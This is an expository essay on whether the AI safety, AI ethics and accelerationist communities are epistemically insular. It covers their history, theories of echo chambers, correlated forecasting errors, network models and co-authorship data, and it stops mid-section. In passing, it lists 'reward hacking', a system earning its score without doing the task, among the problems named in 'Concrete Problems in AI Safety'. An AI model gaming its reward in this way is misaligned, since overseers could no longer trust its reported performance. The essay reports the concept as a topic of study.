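# Epistemic insularity in AI risk communities and how to test it

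## The three communities and their dispute

A group is epistemically insular when it forms its beliefs with little input from informed outsiders or gives their views little weight. In the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), critics have accused three communities of insularity. The AI safety community consists of researchers and funders focused on loss of control, misuse and catastrophic risk from advanced AI. The AI ethics community consists of researchers focused on fairness, accountability and the present harms of deployed systems. Accelerationists believe faster AI development is good and most risk-based restraint is harmful.

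### The AI safety community

The worry that machines will become dominant is older than the people who now organise around it. In a 1960 essay that Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* revisits, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more efficient machines would bring that dominance nearer.

Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces the present community to the Extropians, a techno-optimist mailing list of the 1990s. Its members included the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind. (Justen discloses working for a journalism centre that a major safety funder supports.) Yudkowsky was close to an accelerationist at first, and around 1998 he wanted to reach the Singularity, the point at which machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence, as fast as possible. By 2001 he was trying to work out how to design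 a benevolent system, but he never found an answer that satisfied him.

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It turned to the risks of AI in 2005, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. In 2006, he and the economist Robin Hanson started a blog that was the forerunner of LessWrong, a forum for "rationalists", people who try to reason with fewer cognitive biases. The community also drew members from effective altruism, a movement with roots in Oxford philosophy that uses evidence and reason to find where effort does the most good. Effective altruists first focused on global poverty, but extinction became a higher priority as many of them came to give future people more weight. By 2019, Justen writes, the movement's leading thinkers ranked rogue AI as the most pressing existential threat of the coming century.

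The central fear is of a system more capable than its makers that pursues aims they did not intend and cannot correct. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, credit a paper from 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, with turning this philosophical concern into a technical agenda. The paper named five problems:

- side effects that the designer never wanted
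- "reward hacking", in which a system earns its score without doing the task
- supervision of work that people cannot fully check
- learning by trial and error without dangerous trials
- robustness when conditions differ from those in training

Members disagree, sometimes bitterly, about what to do about the risk. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want AI development to stop. Soares argues in The Public's Radio's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh* that time is running out. Dario Amodei also warns of the risks while running Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and some in Yudkowsky's circle call that hypocrisy. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work that underlies current AI systems, backed the cause in 2023. The agenda has since widened to include job losses and the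 concentration of power.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found that no peer-reviewed conference deals exclusively with AI safety when they tried to assemble the field's literature. Much of the newest work appears as preprints or LessWrong posts, and some never appears at all. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted because many of the field's opinions existed only "in people's heads and in lunchtime conversations". Outsiders can read the preprints but have no access to those conversations.

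### The AI ethics community

The ethics community formed in the mid-2010s, in universities and inside AI companies. Justen credits 2016 research on racial bias in facial recognition and prison-sentencing tools with giving it momentum. It grew out of critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science and technology. Roytburg and Miller contrast it with the safety community: when a system does harm, safety researchers tend to look for a badly specified objective, whereas ethics researchers look at the institutions around the system and find an old inequity that software now repeats at scale. For ethics researchers, "alignment", the project of making AI act in accordance with human values, raises the question of whose values. Their remedies are mostly institutional: regulation, public oversight, and a role in the design for the people a system will affect.

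A large part of the community's case is that the harms it describes are already happening. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) lists policing that falls hardest on people of colour, hiring systems that rate feminine-coded résumés lower, and traumatic, low-paid work that contractors in Kenya did for OpenAI. The best-known member is probably Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company forced her out in 2020 in a dispute over her work on the risks of large language models. Others are Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker, Safiya Umoja Noble, Cathy O'Neil and Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League. Many of the leaders are women or people of colour. Schneier on Security acknowledges that nobody has taken a census, but suggests that having been harmed by such systems often motivates them.

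The AI ethics community, unlike the safety community, has its own peer-reviewed venues. The two largest are the conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which both began in 2018. Justen argues that outside academia, the ethics community has merged into a broader left-leaning coalition that also objects to AI's use of water, energy and copyrighted work.

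### The accelerationists

Accelerationism in its current form began in May 2022, when a pseudonymous Twitter user, Beff Jezos, announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a name that mocks effective altruism. According to Lonsdale's *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, the account belonged to Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had led quantum deep learning at Google X before he founded the computing start-up Extropic.

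The founding argument for e/acc, in Beff's *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, starts from the thermodynamic claim that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy and turn it into entropy. Beff says that life is one such arrangement, intelligence is a faster one, and capitalism is a further form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever makes civilisation grow. He then borrows the biologist R. A. Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. He concludes that regulation slows adaptation by suppressing variance, and adds that a central authority could never model such a chaotic system well enough to steer it. Even if the physics were right, it would not show that people ought to want what the universe "favours". One reader replied with the example of a doctor who declines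 to treat a patient's cancer because the patient's decay will feed the ecosystem.

Most accelerationists make their case without the thermodynamics. They argue that governments will abuse the power to regulate AI, that large companies use safety rules to shut out small rivals, and that delay costs lives which better technology would save. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made the last point in his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of 2023, which called impeding AI "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas, quoted in 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder*, includes "existential risk" and "tech ethics". eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) places in the same camp the former White House AI czar David Sacks, Garry Tan of the start-up incubator Y Combinator and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia.

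Accelerationists speak mainly on X (formerly Twitter), in podcasts and in newsletters. They have no conference like FAccT or forum like LessWrong, and the two studies of research papers, one by Roytburg and Miller and the other by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, leave them out. Justen reports that fewer people call themselves e/acc now than at its peak in 2024, but that the outlook survives in the pro-Trump wing of Silicon Valley. The founders accept some precautions. Bayeslord, another pseudonymous founder, called "reliability engineering" valuable work and disputed that e/acc opposed alignment research.

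### What divides them, and who belongs to none

The safety and ethics communities disagree largely about priorities. Ethics researchers say that speculation about extinction draws money, talent and attention away from people whom AI is harming today. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. They contrast it with the scoping argument, a complaint from engineers that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too hard to translate into changes to a model. Both communities want more restraint than the market supplies, so they disagree with accelerationists. But the alliances shift with the topic. Fortune's *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized* (2023) observed that Whittaker and Andreessen both tie worries about bias in AI to older fights over social-media moderation but draw opposite conclusions.

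The communities overlap. Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by whether their papers used vocabulary from safety, ethics or both. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had used both. The test is generous, since one keyword is enough, but it rules out two completely separate populations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh likewise found shared concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

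Many AI researchers belong to no camp. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, including three devoted to ethics or safety. Only 6,442 of the papers, about 6%, dealt with either subject. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject both utopian and doomsday views of AI and treat it as a "normal technology" like electricity. The computer scientist Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, dismisses their warnings of extinction. eNCA mentions him alongside the accelerationists, but doubting the danger does not make someone an accelerationist. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for American public radio, describes a range of competing voices and ideologies rather than two sides.

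The vocabulary adds to the confusion. "AI safety" once meant practical matters such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, according to ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia*. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine a definition that counts any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI as safety, which would include most of AI ethics. They find that many safety researchers and organisations talk as if the field were something else. "AI risk community" sounds as though it covers everyone who studies the risks of AI, but in practice it often means only the safety community.

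### Putting a probability on catastrophe

People in the dispute, especially in the safety community, often state their fear as a probability, nicknamed P(doom). The number expresses a degree of belief, since there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency. People estimate it by judgement, often by splitting the question into parts. For example, someone who sees a 50% chance that AI far beyond human ability will arrive this century, and a 10% chance that it would then cause human extinction, should put the chance of extinction by that route at 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. Two people's figures are comparable only if they refer to the same event, deadline and conditions. "Existential catastrophe" generally means human extinction or unrecoverable collapse, but studies define it differently.

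Surveys usually report the median forecast, which is the middle answer when the answers are sorted. If five people say 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5%, while the mean is about 21% because of the one extreme answer. The median is less affected by extreme answers, but it doesn't show how much people disagree. For example, the answers 0.1%, 0.1%, 5%, 90% and 90% also have a median of 5%.

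Superforecasters are generalists with a record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, whose team of volunteers competed in a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events, most of which would be settled within about a year. The team scored each forecast by the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0, and gave the name to roughly the top 2% of forecasters each year. The Forecasting Research Institute later recruited superforecasters for its 2022 tournament on existential risk. Because their record comes from short-range questions, nobody knows how far their skill carries over to forecasting the effects of an unprecedented technology decades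 ahead.

Stating beliefs as probabilities is more customary in the AI safety community than in the other two. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues list forecasting as one of four ways the safety community develops and spreads its ideas, along with online community-building, research papers and prize competitions.

Insularity matters here because there is no track record of AI catastrophes to check forecasts against, and if a catastrophe does happen, there may be nobody left to check them. Suppose one forecaster gives catastrophe by a certain year a 5% chance and another gives it 0.1%, and the year passes safely. The first gave this outcome a 95% chance and the second 99.9%, so an observer who trusted them equally at first should now favour the second by only about 51 to 49.

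Readers therefore rely on who believes what, but agreement is weaker evidence when people's views aren't independent. If each of *n* people errs with variance σ², and any two people's errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average estimate is σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With a correlation of 0.5, the average of a hundred people's estimates is about as accurate as the average of two independent ones. This applies equally to a hundred worried researchers who formed their views on one forum and a hundred investors who formed theirs in one set of group chats.

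### A short history of the charge

The safety community has been accused of insularity for almost as long as it has had institutions. Holden Karnofsky, who then assessed charities at GiveWell, made the charge in May 2012 in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. He complained that the institute gave low priority to engaging its critics and was too selective, favouring people who shared its preconceptions when it decided whom to hire and whose feedback to take seriously. When outsiders rejected its arguments, he wrote, it often seemed to conclude that they were less rational, when it should have sharpened or re-examined the arguments. Karnofsky later led Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, which became the field's most influential funder, and he joined Anthropic in 2025.

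Later critics targeted the whole milieu rather than one institute. In 2023 Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven movements that run from transhumanism to effective altruism and longtermism. According to Mathur (2026) in *P(doom)*, the label presents them as overlapping subcultures that grew from the same traditions and assumptions. In late 2025 Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argued that safety researchers had built a "parallel universe" for training, funding and publication, which avoided academia's delays but also lost its scrutiny. Transformer has ties to the community it criticised, as its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

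The charge against the ethics community is more diffuse. Andreessen argued in 2023 that the community's concern with bias and hate speech would impose a "niche morality" on everyone else. Roytburg and Miller described both the safety and ethics literatures as densely insular, based on who writes papers with whom.

E/acc began with its founders' accusation that a monoculture had captured the technology industry and made it afraid of the future. The movement soon faced the same accusation when The New Atlantis, in a largely sympathetic essay, remarked on how "close-knit and online" it was. Justen finds "some degree of echo chambers" in every camp.

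By September 2026, attacks on the safety community had shifted towards its funding. eNCA reported that accelerationists were campaigning against a well-financed doomsday "cult". *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026), written from the safety side, described accounts on X that accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and argued that industry insiders were amplifying these accounts. Accusing a group of being paid differs from accusing it of being insular, because a paid advocate may know the other side's case well.

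## What insularity means and when it is a fault

Someone who calls a group insular may mean that its members never hear from outsiders, that they hear outsiders but don't believe them, that they recruit people who already agree, or that they all learned what they know from the same few sources. These charges need different evidence, and some don't describe a fault. Researchers have often blurred them. *Modeling the Movement of Beliefs* (2025) cites reviews showing that scholars define "bubbles" and "echo chambers" in many ways, which makes some findings impossible to compare.

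### Bubbles and echo chambers

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020) gives influential definitions of both terms. An epistemic bubble is a social network with inadequate coverage because it omits what some relevant sources say. The fault belongs to the network, not its members. Nguyen imagines getting all his news from intelligent, reliable professors of aesthetics. He would hear everything about the New York art scene but might miss that his country was sliding into fascism.

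An echo chamber works through trust. It is a community that meets three conditions:

- Members trust one another far more than they trust non-members.
- The gap exists because the community marks outsiders down as unreliable, malicious or dishonest, and marks insiders up.
- Membership requires agreement with some core beliefs, which include reasons for distrusting outsiders.

Every plausible real case Nguyen has come across also had what he calls a disagreement-reinforcement mechanism. A leader predicts that outsiders will deny the group's beliefs, and when they do, the leader gains credit for the prediction. In the AI dispute, a safety advocate would reason this way if he took every reassurance from an AI company as proof of corruption. So would an accelerationist who took every warning as proof of a paid campaign, or an ethics researcher who took all talk of extinction as proof of a wish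 to distract.

The remedies also differ, since exposure to the missing voices is enough to end a bubble but has no effect in an echo chamber or makes matters worse. Some media researchers found that liberals and conservatives visit the same news sites, and concluded that fears of bubbles and echo chambers were overblown. Nguyen objects that this is evidence only against bubbles, because people can read the other side daily and believe none of it. Citation counts in the AI dispute have the same limit. If safety researchers cited their critics often, that would be evidence against a bubble but would not show whether they gave the critics any credence.

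### Specialists, shared evidence and shared values

Trusting insiders more than outsiders is normal in any field that requires training. Nguyen points out that nobody can check most of what they rely on. He trusts mechanical engineers because their machines work, applied physicists because the engineers trust them, and theoretical physicists because the applied physicists do.

Virologists who ignore anti-vaccine writers are a harder case. Only *inadequate* coverage counts as a bubble, so the virologists are in one only if those writers have relevant evidence that the virologists lack. *The myth of the good epistemic bubble* remarks that definitions like Nguyen's make it natural to treat both "epistemic bubble" and "echo chamber" as inherently pejorative. Anyone who says the virologists are in a bubble therefore needs to say what evidence they are missing.

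The virologists come closer to meeting the conditions for an echo chamber. They trust one another far more than they trust anti-vaccine writers, they regard those writers as unreliable, and they would be slow to accept a colleague who rejected the basics of the field. But Nguyen adds that echo chambers discredit outsiders simply for being outsiders, so virologists who would listen to an unknown statistician with a real error to report in a vaccine trial are not in one. Nguyen also gives the example of an anti-Nazi during the Nazi party's rise. He would have been right to believe that most people around him were corrupt and out to undermine his true beliefs, though his outlook would have resembled that of someone in an echo chamber. An observer therefore can't diagnose an echo chamber from attitudes alone, and has to ask whether the outsiders have earned the distrust.

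Specialists can neglect an idea for good reasons and still be wrong. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined stomach biopsies from more than 1,000 patients, found no bacteria living there, and persuaded most of his field to drop the theory that bacteria cause ulcers. His staining method showed the relevant bacterium poorly. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcers with antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but could not get his results published. The doctors who dismissed him were following the best study they had. The theory revived only after Robin Warren observed the bacterium in 1979. He and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that it causes most ulcers.

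Agreement on good evidence can look like insularity too. Most scientists who accept climate change have never analysed the data and trust the specialists. Nguyen, drawing on the philosophers David Coady and Jennifer Lackey, holds that their agreement is still evidence, because they have good reasons for choosing whom to trust. He contrasts them with a believer in the Paleo diet who chooses his trusted friends because they share that belief. Even if each friend reached it alone, their agreement gives him almost no further evidence for the diet, since he chose them for agreeing.

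Selecting people for shared values need not bias a group's judgement of facts. A cancer charity can hire only people who care about curing cancer and still judge a particular drug fairly. Bias becomes a risk when the test of values also covers beliefs about facts. *What actually is “value-alignment”?*, posted on a forum for effective altruists, alleges that this has happened in their movement. It says that "value-aligned" usually means accepting a package of philosophical, political and methodological views, and rarely means only being dedicated to doing the most good.

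### From insularity to error

Carla Zoe Cremer's *Objections to value alignment between effective altruists* (2020) is the fullest argument that insularity makes this community unreliable. It draws on her experience of effective altruism between 2015 and 2020 and is about the whole movement, in which she thought AI safety had the highest prestige. Commenters on the post objected to most of her premises.

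Cremer first argues that effective altruists will make mistakes, and need ways of noticing them, because they try to do the most good when nobody has settled what is good. One commenter replied that the movement is less ambitious than that. Nearly every ethical theory favours reducing the risk of extinction, the commenter argued, so the people working on it resemble an interest group that speaks for the future and can reasonably be single-minded. Cremer's post had already rejected this comparison, arguing that a movement trying to steer humanity's future can't call itself one advocate among many. The reply also addresses only values. Almost everybody opposes extinction, but people disagree about how likely AI is to cause it, and an interest group can be wrong about that.

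Cremer then argues that people who choose colleagues for their values end up thinking alike. In a 2019 survey, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, compared with 23% of philosophers in a separate survey. Consequentialism is the view that the outcomes of an act determine whether it is right. Cremer allows that the effective altruists may be correct, but suspects selection or groupthink. A commenter found the figure unsurprising, since consequentialism goes naturally with wanting to improve the world. The survey concerns ethics, so it doesn't show that effective altruists think alike about AI, and Cremer acknowledges that data on cognitive diversity are scarce.

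People who think alike share blind spots. Cremer calls an assumption "mute" when its holders don't realise they hold it, and argues that it comes to light only when somebody disagrees vehemently and the group takes that person seriously. Some commenters accepted the blind spots for the sake of speed. One argued that a young movement needs uniformity to attract talent and settle on anything, and can relax it later. Another cited the advice that early start-ups should be homogeneous because they are more likely to fail by being slow than by being wrong. People who fear an imminent catastrophe may make the same choice, but their belief that time is short is one of the beliefs that need checking, so they can't use it to decide whether checking is worth the time.

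Outsiders could notice what insiders miss, but Cremer claims that effective altruists trust one another more than the average academic expert, and investigate an outside criticism only when an insider, possibly an influential one, finds it plausible. Several commenters defended the distance from academia. One said that reviewers dismiss AI safety papers because they don't care about the papers' purpose. Another said that journals kept rejecting David Roodman's review of research on prison and crime because it contained nothing new, even though it found fatal flaws in about half of the leading studies. But another commenter said that peer review had improved every paper they had put through it.

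Cremer's sharper objection was that members adjust their probabilities towards extreme predictions because other members made them. A commenter answered that forecasters should weight opinions by expertise, and that effective altruists often are the experts on extreme events. Whether they are is a crux, a question whose answer would change people's view of the main dispute. Deferring to people who have spent years thinking about AI catastrophe is sensible if those years made them better at forecasting it, but circular, as in the Paleo example, if the years mostly reflect who was worried to begin with.

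Cremer's last premise is that insiders don't correct the group either. They defer to admired leaders and are afraid of looking slow, while the leaders give money and jobs to people like themselves, so the problem grows. Commenters largely agreed that people defer to leaders. One thought this was more common at the movement's edges than among people doing the work, and another thought the movement tolerated dissent better than almost any other and had become better at correcting itself. Both sides rely on personal impressions. Cremer also reports that others shared her worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. If so, a public comment thread would under-represent them.

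Even if every premise holds, it follows only that errors last longer in an insular group, which doesn't help identify which of its beliefs are errors. Insularity makes a group's agreement weaker evidence for its beliefs, but anyone who rejects those beliefs still needs to answer the arguments for them. Cremer said she didn't know how far the mechanism she described was at work.

### How much twenty opinions are worth

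A head count shows how much shared sources cost. Take *n* people, any two of whom make errors with correlation ρ. The effective sample size, as *Effective Sample Size* (2014) explains, is the number of uncorrelated people whose average would be equally precise. Setting the earlier formula for the variance of the *n* people's average equal to σ²/*m*, the variance for *m* uncorrelated people, gives

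*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Twenty people with a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 1.9, independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to 6.9. Recruiting more people with a correlation of 0.5 hardly helps, because *m*, the equivalent number of independent people, can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2 in this case. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached the same general result for any set of dependent sources.

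Adding one outsider who is just as error-prone as each of the twenty, but whose errors are uncorrelated with theirs, raises the total from 1.9 to 2.9, provided she gets about a third of the weight. A plain average of all 21 people would give her less than 5%, and the total would reach only about 2.1. A poll that weights everyone equally therefore loses most of the benefit of including a dissenter from another background.

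The correlation in this formula is between people's *errors*. Twenty people who agree because they are all right have no errors to correlate. Since nobody knows the answer on AI catastrophe, ρ is hard to estimate there, and the 0.5 is only an illustration. People can also misuse this reasoning. Nguyen notes that conspiracy theorists often treat independent witnesses as copies of a single source, which lets them dismiss a thousand climate scientists at once. Someone who says that all worried AI researchers are repeating one forum, or that all sceptics are repeating one investor, needs to show how the view spread from that source.

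Discussion makes people's errors less independent, but it can also make them smaller. Stafford's *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes* describes a study by Joaquin Navajas and colleagues in which the pooled answers from a few small-group debates were more accurate than the average of a large crowd.

### When less communication helps

Cremer's argument assumes that more contact makes a group more reliable, but the philosopher Kevin Zollman built models in which it can make a group less reliable. Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment that is better than the old one. Their estimates of the probability that the new treatment is better are 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think is best, so only the last two test the new one. Both get mildly discouraging results,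 each with probability 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. Since it is better, the chance of two such results is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. When all four pool the results, even the highest estimate falls to 0.46. All four then work on the old treatment, which produces no evidence about the new one, so they never return to the better treatment. If the most optimistic researcher had not heard about her colleague's result, her estimate would have fallen only to about 0.56, and she would have run another trial.

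Zollman then simulated larger groups in three arrangements: a cycle, in which each researcher sees only two neighbours' results; a wheel, which adds one researcher linked to everyone; and a complete network, in which everyone sees everything. Over 10,000 runs at each size, the cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often, though the complete network was much faster. The cycle did better because a run of unlucky results reached only a few researchers, and some of the others kept testing the better treatment until better data came in.

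This is the best theoretical defence of a separate community for an unpopular idea. While most AI researchers ignored the risk of losing control of AI, a forum where people took it seriously may have kept the hypothesis alive long enough for somebody to test it. But in networks of six people, Zollman found that groups learned better when each person's contacts had fewer links to one another, and he advised against splitting a network into disconnected parts. A community whose members talk constantly to one another and seldom to outsiders has the dense links that spread an unlucky result, but few of the outside links that would correct it.

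The model also makes strong assumptions. Researchers already know exactly how well the old option works, and they learn about the new one only by trying it. They know the few values its success rate could take, report results honestly, and update by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Most importantly, they can run trials repeatedly, which nobody can do with an AI catastrophe.

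Even within the model, the effect depends heavily on the numbers chosen. Zollman had mostly compared success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, varied the numbers. With six researchers, the cycle's advantage shrank to about two percentage points when the better option's success rate was 0.51, and vanished at 0.53. With a hundred researchers and Zollman's original rates, the complete network succeeded 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average, while the cycle always succeeded but took 1,977. They concluded that cutting communication is bad general advice, since collecting more data or trying both options works better. They also cite a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner in which some researchers push a conclusion for reasons unrelated to its truth. Well-connected networks do better in that model, which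 matters in a field where companies have billions at stake.

The value of *transient* diversity holds up across models. A group should disagree for long enough to avoid dropping a good theory early, and then settle. Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that sparse networks and many other aids to group problem-solving work by maintaining this diversity. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* warns that the same mechanisms can keep a community from agreeing on a theory that has already proved itself. An experiment with human participants points to intermittent communication as a compromise. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* reports that people who saw their group's solutions only every third round still explored on their own, and copied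 good ideas when somebody found them.

### Why reasonable people can go on disagreeing

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their posterior probabilities for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is a probability before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is one after it. Common knowledge means that both people know the figures, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. The theorem seems to support the conclusion that if two well-informed groups talk at length and still disagree, one of them is being irrational.

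The proof starts with the smallest event that contains the true state of the world and is common knowledge between the two people. The first person's private information divides this event into pieces, and her posterior is the same number, *q*₁, in every piece. The probability given the whole event is therefore also *q*₁. By the same reasoning about the second person, that probability is *q*₂, so *q*₁ and *q*₂ are equal.

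Aumann illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias, where two people at first think every bias equally likely. Each privately sees one toss. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3, while the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they hear each other's figures, both can work out that there was one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2. If each had seen a number of tosses unknown to the other, a single exchange might not be enough, but they would eventually agree if they kept announcing their revised figures.

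The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage reproduced by Econlib (2015), concluded that honest disagreement of this kind is impossible in theory, though they acknowledged that Aumann's result needs strong assumptions. Aumann was more cautious. He observed that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree strongly about probabilities, and suggested this may be because they start from different priors or suspect each other of systematic bias.

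Both explanations fit AI risk. There are no past cases to set a starting probability, so two careful people can begin with very different estimates. Public forecasts about AI also come from people with companies to fund or causes to promote, and a listener who doubts that a stated figure is sincere lacks the common knowledge the theorem requires. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, likewise call the assumption of identical priors problematic and note that disagreements often survive a thorough briefing and joint deliberation. An echo chamber would also produce lasting disagreement, but for a worse reason, which is that its members treat an outsider's figure as carrying no information. Lasting disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either side is insular, but it is a reason to look at how each weighs the other's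 testimony.

### Movement, convergence and accuracy

Experiments that bring opponents together can measure three outcomes that are easy to confuse. A belief *moves* when someone changes the probability they assign to it. Two sides *converge* when the gap between their probabilities narrows. A belief becomes more *accurate* when it gets closer to the truth.

Suppose one side gives a catastrophe a 20% chance and the other gives it 1%. After a debate, they say 25% and 2%. The difference between their estimates has grown from 19 to 23 percentage points, but the ratio has fallen from 20 to 12.5, so by that measure they have converged. Researchers studying small probabilities have to specify which measure they are using, ideally before collecting the data.

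Changing one's views isn't a measure of open-mindedness either. People sometimes change their views to please others, and someone who already knew the other side's arguments has no reason to change theirs on hearing them again. The two sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament converged only minimally, which is consistent with stubbornness but also with having already heard most of the arguments.

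Two sides can become more accurate without converging. If the best estimate given all the evidence were 50%, for example, sides that moved from 20% and 1% to 30% and 11% would both have improved, but the gap between them would be the same. People can also converge on a wrong answer by copying each other. *How wise is the crowd* (Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier, 2025) shows that agreement is a sign of accuracy under a wide range of conditions, provided that people made their estimates independently and without bias. Agreement that two communities reach before they meet is therefore better evidence of accuracy than agreement they reach by talking. Researchers can't measure a forecast's accuracy until the outcome is known, so for forecasts about 2100 they can score only related questions with earlier deadlines.

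For each meaning of insularity, the table lists the observation that would reveal it and an innocent explanation that a researcher would need to rule out. One observation uses homophily, the share of a network's ties that join members of the same group.

| Meaning of insularity | Observation that would reveal it | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Closed network | More homophily in co-authorship or citation than in a randomised version of the same network | The groups study different questions |
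| Epistemic bubble | Members can't state the main outside arguments, and change their minds when they hear them | The omitted sources had nothing relevant to add |
| Echo chamber | Members give the same argument less weight when it comes from an outsider, whatever that person's record | The outsiders have earned the distrust |
| Selection for agreement | Employers or funders favour people who already hold the group's factual beliefs | The job requires shared goals or particular skills |
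| Shared sources | Members' forecasts miss in the same direction on questions with known answers, and their reasons trace back to a few people or texts | The event surprised everyone, including outsiders |
| Suppressed dissent | Anonymous answers differ from what members say publicly | Members keep quiet outside their own specialism |

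## Who writes with and cites whom

Co-authorship is the easiest contact between researchers to count, because every paper lists its authors. In a co-authorship network, a tie joins two people who have written a paper together. High homophily, or a large share of ties within groups, can be a sign of a closed group, but the share means little without a baseline. If two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random, about half of all ties would fall within a group. Researchers therefore compare the observed share with a null model, a randomised version of the data that shows the share expected by chance.

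### Co-authors at twelve conferences

Roytburg and Miller made the first large-scale count of co-authorship between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. They collected papers from 2020 to 2025 at 12 conferences: four on AI and machine learning in general, five on language processing, two on ethics (AIES and FAccT) and one on secure and trustworthy machine learning. A search for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms cut the collection to 11,831 papers. Tested on 225 papers whose subjects they already knew, the search caught 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but its false-positive rates were 41% and 56%. They therefore had a language model read titles and abstracts and discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442. Two people who checked 120 of the model's decisions each agreed with more than 90% of them.

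Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing the number of safety terms it matched by the total number of safety and ethics terms it matched. They labelled papers scoring 1 "pure safety" (2,874 papers), those scoring 0 "pure ethics" (2,959), and those in between "mixed" (609). They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers. They then dropped authors with only one paper, because the network was otherwise too sparse to analyse, leaving 4,564.

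Homophily in this network was 83.1%. For safety researchers, 73.5% of ties were with other safety researchers, and for ethics researchers 68.2% were with other ethics researchers. It may look odd that the overall figure is higher than both of the others. The reason is that a tie between the groups counts against each group separately but only once in the total. For every such cross-group tie, the percentages imply about 2.77 ties within safety and 2.15 within ethics:

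- safety: 2.77 / (2.77 + 1) = 73.5%
- ethics: 2.15 / (2.15 + 1) = 68.2%
- overall: (2.77 + 2.15) / (2.77 + 2.15 + 1) = 83.1%

The same ratios give the share of ties that would fall within a group by chance. Each tie has two ends, so there are 11.84 ends for every cross-group tie, of which 2 × 2.77 + 1 = 6.54, or 55.2%, belong to safety researchers. If the ends were paired at random, 0.552² + 0.448², or about 51%, of ties would be within a group. The actual share is about 32 percentage points higher, out of a possible 49. This excess as a fraction of the maximum is called the assortativity coefficient. It is about 0.66 here, on a scale where 0 means random mixing and 1 means complete separation.

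Roytburg and Miller used two null models to test whether chance could explain the homophily. One keeps the network as it is and shuffles the safety and ethics labels among the authors. The other keeps each author's number of co-authors but randomises who they are. They ran each model 1,000 times, and the real homophily was higher than either would plausibly produce (*p* < 0.01). The way they labelled the authors might still explain part of it.

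### What happened to the mixed authors

About half of the repeat authors were "mixed", but the arithmetic above includes only ties within safety, within ethics or between the two. The same arithmetic reproduces the other homophily figures that Roytburg and Miller report, to within rounding.

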